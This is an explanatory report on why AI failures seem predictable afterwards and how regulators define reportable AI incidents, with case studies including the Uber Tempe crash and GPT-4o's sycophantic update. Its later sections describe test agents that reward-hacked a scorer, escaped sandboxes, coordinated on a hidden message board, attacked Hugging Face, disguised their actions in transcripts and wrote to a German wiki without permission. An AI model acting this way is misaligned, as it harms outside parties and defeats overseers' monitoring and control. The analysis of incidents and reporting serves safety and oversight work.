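In other cases experts see the warning and get used to it. Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 disaster in which the shuttle's rubber seals failed. Engineers first found heat damage on a seal in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for such damage, so they studied it, decided that the seal still had a safety margin, and classed the risk as acceptable. They did the same when later flights came back with more damage, and every safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*.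 On her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and only an outsider or somebody looking back could see how far their standard for acceptable risk had moved.

The same could happen at the shop with the refund chatbot. The first wrong refund would alarm the manager, but after a year of wrong refunds that the shop could afford, she might treat them as a running cost and overlook them when the shop starts selling $4,000 espresso machines.

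### Why accidents look predictable afterwards

People who learn how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this *hindsight bias* in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In his first experiment, five groups of students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group knew only the account. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had happened, so he misinformed at least three of them.

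| Outcome | Average probability from students who did not know the result | Average probability from students who thought this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students rated every outcome between 15 and 23 percentage points more likely when they believed it had happened. They also gave more weight to the facts in the account that fitted the supposed outcome.

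In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had heard a result to answer as they would have done without it. In the third, he asked students who had heard the result to guess the answers of others who had not. In both, knowing the result still biased their answers towards it. So it doesn't help much to ask an investigator to ignore what she knows or to imagine herself in the staff's position.

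Hindsight can also distort people's memory of their own predictions. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had. In *The Hindsight Bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a small effect on average. The bias is still a good reason to prefer a dated document to anyone's recollection.

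### Accidents that follow from a reasonable belief

Sometimes nobody gave a useful warning because the experts all believed something false. The sociologist John Downer defines an *epistemic accident* as one caused by a technical assumption that was wrong, although people had good reasons to hold it at the time.

The main example in *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011) is a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines that lost a large part of its roof in flight in 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Engineers had believed that a crack in the fuselage would run as far as the next reinforcing strap, turn aside and open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. They had tested this by driving blades into pressurised fuselages. Those fuselages were otherwise sound, but the Aloha plane had many tiny cracks along a row of rivets, and these joined up.

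Downer argues that no amount of care can rule out accidents caused by engineers' false beliefs, because engineers also rely on their beliefs when they decide what to test. He expects these accidents to be more common in new technologies. They differ from the accidents Perrow described, which come from chance combinations of small failures that are very unlikely to recur. A false belief can bring down every aircraft whose design relies on it, but engineers can correct it once they find it.

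The example is open to dispute. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident on the airline's maintenance programme, which had not found the damage, and Boeing had warned airlines about this type of joint years earlier. So people knew that the joint could deteriorate, but not that the roof could come off.

A belief can also stop being reasonable when new evidence is published. Until early 2025, a company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code could reasonably have expected the effects to stay within programming, since most specialists apparently expected the same. If the model had then given a customer dangerous medical advice, this could have counted as an epistemic accident. A company that did the same today would be ignoring a published result.

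### A test for claims of predictability

Anyone who claims that a failure was predictable should be able to answer four questions:

- Did somebody record a warning, with a date, before the event?
- How specific was it?
- Did it reach a person who could have acted on it?
- How many similar warnings came to nothing?

Dating a warning guards against hindsight bias. A warning should also be specific, because a vague one fits almost any outcome. "AI agents are risky" would cover a wrong refund, a deleted database and a stolen password, and would help prevent none of them. The engineer's memo warns that "refund the amount" will produce wrong refunds in orders with several items. This is specific about the kind of failure, so the manager can learn what to change if she reads the memo.

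People tend to forget warnings that came to nothing. Suppose that a system is run for 1,000 weeks and has a serious failure in ten of them. An alarm goes off before the failure in nine of those ten weeks, but alarms also go off in 99 of the other 990. An investigator who studies only the failures will find an alarm before nearly all of them and may think the staff reckless. But the staff heard 108 alarms, and only nine of them, or one in 12, came before a failure.

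This doesn't excuse them if responding would have caused little disruption. A one-in-12 chance of a disaster is a very good reason to stop a test for an hour, though perhaps not to close a factory for a month. So whether people should have acted depends on how disruptive acting would have been as well as on how likely the failure was.

Leaving out the uneventful cases can also hide a real warning. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers discussed whether cold weather endangered the seals. They looked only at flights that had come back with damage. Some of these had launched on cool days and others on warm days, so temperature seemed to matter little. A presidential commission later added the flights without damage. All four launches with the joints below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

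### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in such a situation, but her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

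Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber's managers could guard against inattentive operators by reviewing their behaviour afterwards, but according to the Board "they rarely did so". The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and traced them to the company's safety culture. Raji and Dobbe incorrectly give this "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

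There were warnings on record before the Uber crash in Tempe. In September 2017 the same Board published its findings on the Tesla crash in Florida, including the driver's over-reliance on the automation. A month later Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one. According to a later report by the news site The Information, Robbie Miller, a manager in the test programme, wrote to executives five days before the crash. He complained that the cars were routinely having accidents, usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the software, and that in February a car was damaged nearly every other day.

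Miller's email does well on the first three questions. It had a date, identified the two things that would fail together, and went to people who could have taken cars off the road. But five days gave a large company little time to respond. Earlier crashes may also have made the email less alarming. The Board counted 37 crashes of Uber's cars in self-driving mode in the preceding year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Staff could easily have learned that crashes in the programme were frequent, minor and mostly someone else's fault, and Vaughan would expect people who had learned this to take a warning less seriously.

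Uber could therefore have expected that an operator would eventually be looking away when the software failed, although nobody could have predicted the date or the victim. A second operator or regular checks of the recordings would have reduced the risk at a modest cost, without anyone needing to know those details.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, lennxa quotes OpenAI's account of a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty *sycophancy*. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

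OpenAI later wrote that, before the release, some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The warning was not very specific. Testers did not explicitly mention sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The people deciding on the release received the warning and weighed it against automated evaluations that looked good and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version.

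The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and the trial overrule the testers' impressions. He may be right, but he wrote this a week after the release, when people already knew that the testers had been correct. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how often testers find a new model slightly off and nothing goes wrong. If they have such doubts before half of all releases, the doubts are little help in predicting which release will fail.

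A stronger criticism is that OpenAI had no test for a failure it already knew about. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", yet none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked it. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had reported in 2023 that five leading assistants were sycophantic, and that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. That preference also makes the user trial weak evidence. Users would probably like a model that had started to flatter them, so a good result was no reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

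### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards in isolated environments called *sandboxes*, where the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage.

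METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Because of a flaw in the test, many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve. They had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to defeat.

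Outsiders had warned about this kind of failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces reward hacking back at least a decade, to a program that collected points in a boat race instead of finishing. METR gave a much more specific warning in May 2026, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside four companies, including OpenAI. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments hard to shut down, but expected that to change considerably within months.

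OpenAI also had a warning from a different model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish a result on a public website, although its user had told it to post only to an internal channel. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI paused the model's internal use, added safeguards and restored limited access, all before the attack on Hugging Face became public. It published the account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its own agents were probably behind the attack.

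The most specific warnings came from the test environment itself. The agents had started leaving each other messages on a shared internal service on 12 May, two months before the intrusion, so the case had an incubation period much like Turner's. OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions on which people noticed that something was wrong:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
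|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board or its importance |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
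| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and let the tests resume on 7 July |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. The warnings were dated, and the one on 27 June identified the test, described what its agents were doing, and reached people who could have stopped the run. But when leaders had to decide a week later whether the tests could resume, they did not understand why the message board that the responders had already found mattered.

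Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events accurately, but a list of warnings that came true leaves out all the false ones. The staff were probably not more alarmed on 27 June because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe and attack software, so the alert looked like the test working as planned. But stopping the run would have been a minor setback for OpenAI compared with an intrusion into another company, so even a one-in-12 chance that the alert was serious would have justified it. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

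The company has been inconsistent about how much it blames itself. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

Other details look like warnings only in hindsight. In May, agents in separate training runs had already used other people's publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. This was at most a weak sign of who the victim would be, since OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the activity of 26 May with the July attack, and the records of so many agents presumably mention many other companies.

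The scale of the cooperation was new. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 earlier cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. No agent in these 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records. In July, however, about 7% of the transcripts METR examined were false in places because agents had disguised what they were doing, though only on a small scale. People who knew the earlier cases could have expected agents to cheat and leave their sandboxes, but had much less reason to expect hundreds of them to divide up the work.

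OpenAI had tested the sandbox before using it, and the agents escaped through weaknesses that nobody had known about. Its belief that the agents were isolated may therefore have been reasonable at the beginning of May, which would make their first escape an epistemic accident in Downer's sense. By 5 July the belief was no longer reasonable, because some OpenAI staff had seen agents communicate and reach the internet, and the repairs addressed the weaknesses that responders had found but not the possibility that the agents would find others.

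METR had also said that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its cases if companies had used it. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It now says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, for its review of the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, so the monitors it had in June might have done worse.

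Opinions after the event ranged widely. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said his team had seen an agent get beyond its intended network in 2019. His story is good evidence that such escapes were possible, but he told it to Axios in August 2026, so the interview doesn't show that anybody at OpenAI had heard it in time. Experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) called the weaknesses in the companies' test environments preventable. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026), an expert named Torr spoke of an "unforeseen eventuality" of a sort that would become "increasingly common". If he expects more of them, he now foresees this kind of event, even if he didn't foresee this particular one. Platformer quoted the blogger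 Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" if he had published them as fiction.

METR did not check OpenAI's account of who in the company knew what. The agents' earlier behaviour in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside METR's remit, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. OpenAI's admissions are credible because they are embarrassing, but the three occasions in the table are the ones the company chose to report.

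### Incident databases as warnings

A company can learn what could go wrong before it has an accident of its own. Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, and each dated report is a warning to everyone else who uses a similar system.

Someone warning about invented court citations can estimate how many cases courts will find in a month, but not which lawyers will be involved. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world covered the case, but lawyers went on making the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. If courts are finding two cases a day, they should find about 60 in the next month. If the cases are independent and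 the rate holds, the number will be between 45 and 75 in about 19 months out of 20.

The forecast is for the number of cases in which a court notices invented citations and describes them in a decision. That number would also rise if opposing lawyers checked citations more carefully, even if invented citations became no more common. A lawyer can't use it to estimate how likely her own brief is to contain an invented case, because nobody counts the briefs written with AI that contain none.

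A study of harm to children has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or credibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from a collection called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. For each incident they recorded the type of harm and the failure most directly involved:

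| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour, such as errors and invented facts | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers consider the model's error ordinary and attribute the severity to the surrounding procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the alarm before the police responded. They conclude that model tests alone cannot anticipate the harms people report most often.

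The conclusion is plausible and agrees with what safety engineers say about whole systems, but the counts support it less strongly than they appear to. Two researchers coded the incidents independently. On a sample of 150, their agreement about the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Firm conclusions usually require more than 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. They also allowed only one main failure per incident, and the detector case could arguably have been classed under deployment instead of the model's behaviour. News reports may overstate deployment failures, since a journalist can more easily find out that a school had no confirmation step than why a model made a mistake. Despite the paper's title, the dataset does not record whether the systems had passed any benchmark.

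Jiao and colleagues warn that their figures describe what people report, not how often children come to harm. The most commonly reported specific harm to individual children was sexualisation, often through fake nude images, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. This does not show that sexualisation is four times as common, because a fake image circulating in a school is a distinct event that parents, police and journalists can recognise, while a child may become dependent on a chatbot over several months without any single event to report.

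Suppose 1,000 children suffer one kind of harm and a tenth of the cases reach the news, while 50,000 suffer another kind and only one case in 1,000 reaches the news. A database would then contain 100 cases of the first and 50 of the second. The rarer harm would look twice as common, although the other affects 50 times as many children. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The incidents in the study increased sharply after 2022, but so did the number of children using AI and the number of journalists writing about it.

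The number of incidents depends on how they are counted. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor that supplied most of the child-related cases. The entry, which is dated 23 August and has a machine-written summary, combines the July attack on Hugging Face with separate events at Meta and Anthropic. It would count as one incident by entry but three by company.

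Failures inside companies are the least likely to appear in collections of incidents. The blog post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls it fortunate that OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, because the public would not otherwise have learned about the failures within OpenAI. METR cannot rule out incidents much more severe than its 44, which companies may have kept to themselves or never noticed. Legal duties to report could make collections more complete, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times that nothing went wrong. Anthropic's search for similar break-ins among its own tests is one of the few cases with both numbers. According to the design company ZURB, Anthropic found three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000.

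## Which events must be reported to regulators

Companies can comply with a duty to report incidents only if they can tell which events count, and official definitions differ a great deal. If a shop's AI system mistakenly refunds $180 for a $30 kettle, that is probably an AI incident under the OECD's definition, because the system's error led to a loss of property. The shop would not have to report it under the EU's AI Act. California's law on advanced AI mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes.

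### Six official definitions

The oldest definition comes from American aviation. The federal regulation 49 CFR 830.2 defines an *aircraft accident* as an occurrence during the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The regulation defines these outcomes in enough detail that an airline seldom has to guess whether an event qualifies. For example, a broken arm counts as a serious injury but a simple fracture of a finger does not. An *incident* is any other occurrence that affects or could affect the safety of operations. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of every accident and of certain listed incidents, such as a fire in flight, and must send a written report within ten days of an accident.

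The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a crash-reporting order in 2021 and amended it for the third time in 2025. It covers crashes of self-driving cars and of cars with assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sends someone to hospital, within five days. They must report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

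Governments can build on the OECD's 2024 definitions, which impose no duties themselves. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The kettle refund would have been an AI hazard if it had failed because the customer's card had expired.

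Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which the law defines by the enormous amount of computation that goes into training them. It has four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

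- Somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

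A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

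New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both laws use essentially California's definition with a shorter deadline. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of very large harm.

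| Definition | Actual or possible harm | Severity | Link to the system | Malfunction needed | Surprise needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation: accident | Actual | Death, serious injury or substantial damage | Occurs during operation | No | No | Immediately, with a written report in 10 days |
| US aviation: incident | Possible harm is enough | No minimum | Occurs during operation | No | No | Immediately, for listed kinds only |
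| NHTSA: crash | Actual | Damage over $1,000 for self-driving cars, more for assistance systems | System on in the last 30 seconds | No | No | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes |
| OECD: AI incident | Actual | No minimum | Direct or indirect cause | No | No | None |
| OECD: AI hazard | Possible | No minimum | Plausible future cause | No | No | None |
| EU: serious incident | Actual | Mostly death or "serious" harm | Direct or indirect cause | No | No | 2 to 15 days, or "without undue delay" |
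| California: critical safety incident | Actual, except for deception | Injury, death or catastrophe | Cause | No, but some kinds involve loss of control | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York: RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | No | 72 hours |

### Harm and its connection to the system

Most of the definitions that create reporting duties for AI companies cover only events that harmed somebody or something. This fits badly with one purpose of reporting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. But a company that narrowly avoids a death has no serious incident to report, so the authority may get its first warning only after somebody has died, when a report can only help prevent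 further harm.

California's fourth category is the exception, because a model's deception can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face disguised what they were doing, so that case comes fairly close to qualifying. However, they would have to have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and in a way that demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta judge that no escape of AI agents so far has clearly qualified.

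The European definition covers harm to health, property and the environment only if it is serious, and disruption of the electricity grid only if it is serious and irreversible. It does not require infringements of fundamental rights to be serious. If an AI recruitment tool unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnic origin, that could be enough to meet the definition.

The definitions also differ in how much a company has to know about the cause. NHTSA's order relies on timing instead. If the driving system was on 25 seconds before a crash, the company must report it, even if a human driver ran into the back of the car at a red light. Most of the crashes in Uber's test programme would probably be reportable today, although it was usually another vehicle that hit the Uber car. The order therefore collects many crashes that the software did not cause, but companies cannot avoid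 reporting by blaming the other driver.

A rule based on timing wouldn't work for most other AI systems. For example, a patient may follow a chatbot's bad advice for weeks before she falls ill, and her doctor may never hear about the chatbot. The EU therefore relies on the company's judgement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that, for high-risk systems, the deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. A reasonable likelihood is a lower standard than proof, but a company that doesn't investigate may never reach it.

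### Accidents without surprise

None of the six texts requires the event to be unexpected, a condition that Amodei and colleagues included in their 2016 definition of an accident. Under the current order, Tesla would have to report the Florida crash even if its engineers had expected Autopilot to miss an obstacle eventually.

If only unexpected harm were reportable, a company that had forecast a failure could argue that it did not have to report it. The shop's engineer expects five wrong refunds a day. If those refunds were serious enough to report, her forecast would exempt all five. Regulators would also have to find out what people in the company had believed beforehand. That is hard even for an investigator with six months and the power to demand documents, and harder still for an employee who must complete a form within days.

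Aviation law goes further and disregards intention as well. It defines an accident by its outcome, so if a pilot deliberately crashes a plane and kills the passengers, the event is an aircraft accident, although the police may take over the investigation. Of these texts, only aviation law uses the word "accident" for a reportable event, and it does so even when somebody expected and intended the event. The word in an accident report therefore doesn't imply that the airline could not have known or did not mean it.

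Drug law shows that a reporting rule based on whether an event was unexpected can work if the law specifies whose expectations count. Under 21 CFR 314.80, companies that sell medicines in the United States have 15 days to report side effects that are both serious and unexpected. A side effect is unexpected if it is missing from the drug's current labelling, or is more specific or severe than the labelling indicates. Because the labelling is public, nobody has to reconstruct what the company's doctors thought. Known side effects go into periodic reports.

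A developer's system card could in principle serve the same purpose for AI. If the developer predicted in the card that a model would invent the results of tool calls in 200 out of 100,000 replies, it could report those cases in bulk and send urgent reports only for new kinds of failure or for rates well above the forecast. However, developers might list every failure they could think of to avoid writing urgent reports.

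California's law has a condition that is nearly the opposite of the 2016 one. A catastrophic risk must be *foreseeable*, so a developer could argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen does not belong in the second category. The developer would still have to report the event if they had lost control of the model and somebody had been injured.

### Two European routes

A company in the EU may have to report under Article 73 or Article 55 of the AI Act. The two articles cover different products, and their reports go to different offices.

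Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that selects job applicants, assesses borrowers or controls a safety component of a machine. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority of the country where it happened. It generally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but ten if somebody has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The refund chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, which is one reason the shop would have nothing to report.

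The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The guidance was still a draft in January 2026, when companies expected the reporting duty to begin that August. An amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This in effect postpones reporting under Article 73, since companies are unlikely to owe reports before their systems count as high-risk. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives the December 2027 date for a related duty, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before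 using it.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It covers *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, which in practice means the most capable models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty only since 2 August 2026.

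Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The deadlines for these models are in the *Code of Practice*, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining kinds of serious harm. Fortune (2026) wrongly wrote that Article 55 itself sets limits of 15 days, and two days for the most severe incidents.

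The five-day category is important because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A signatory that follows the Code would report a serious breach even if it caused none of the four results in the Act. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission has described such breaches as serious incidents in its non-binding guidelines.

The Code doesn't require companies to report near misses individually to the AI Office, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found three places where it covers them. Signatories use information about near misses to identify risks. They must also reassess their safety framework, or update their report on a model, if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

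### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, four security researchers published an investigation of DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. They attributed 14,666 changes on 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The agents used the wiki to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.

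AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) gives a higher number of messages, about 18,000. The agents had permission to read the site but not to write to it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported this to the Commission, though most suggest that it did. On 7 September, journalists in Brussels asked the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, about the wiki. According to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine, he replied that "in this case" he could confirm an incident report from OpenAI. A Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, also presents his reply as being about the wiki. But 11 days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported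 the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki incident.

Regnier's answer is better evidence than Euractiv's article, because he speaks for the office that receives the reports and was answering a question about the wiki, which Euractiv mentioned only in passing. But he would not say when the report arrived, and he could have meant the earlier one about Hugging Face. OpenAI probably filed a report on the wiki. A statement from OpenAI or the office giving the report's date and subject would confirm whether it did.

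Even if OpenAI did file a report, it may not have been required to. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and Hennis found no published account of a breach of fundamental-rights law. The remaining criterion is serious harm to property. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems lists the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage among the factors to consider. People can usually reverse changes to a wiki, so the damage was probably neither grave nor lasting, though volunteers had to clean up thousands of pages.

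The case for a duty to report is stronger under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Agents that write where they may only read, and probe a site for weaknesses, are doing something like a cyberattack, but it is less clear that this one was serious. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classed the takeover as an incident that had led to harm. A machine wrote the entry and it doesn't represent the OECD's official view, but the classification follows from a definition with no minimum severity.

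OpenAI would have had several reasons to file anyway. A company that reads the threshold too narrowly risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whereas an unnecessary report takes some staff time and draws some attention. Reporting is also less risky for a company that has signed the Code, because signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission takes the same position in its reporting template for these models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Hennis adds that OpenAI had just told the public it needed to disclose more, so insisting on a narrow reading would have been awkward.

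How much credit the company deserves depends on when it reported to the Commission, and that date is missing. A report in July would have given the Commission new information, but by 5 September anyone could read the same information online.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied a low threshold consistently. In September, independent researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident but had received no formal report. There may have been nothing to report if OpenAI's account is right, but the incident looks much like the wiki case if the researchers are right.

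Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the much more serious intrusion into Hugging Face, which it did report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover the intrusion, since it caused none of the four results.

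### The Commission's questions

Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their agents' attacks before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after finding their voluntary accounts insufficient, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports, citing Euronews.

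On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies another set of questions, which Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described to journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. Uuk, citing a Commission spokesperson, adds that it asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

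Virkkunen said that companies do send incident reports but that these don't give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is a more basic problem than a narrow definition, because a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident never starts if the company doesn't notice it. Outsiders found both the wiki and the RubyGems activity.

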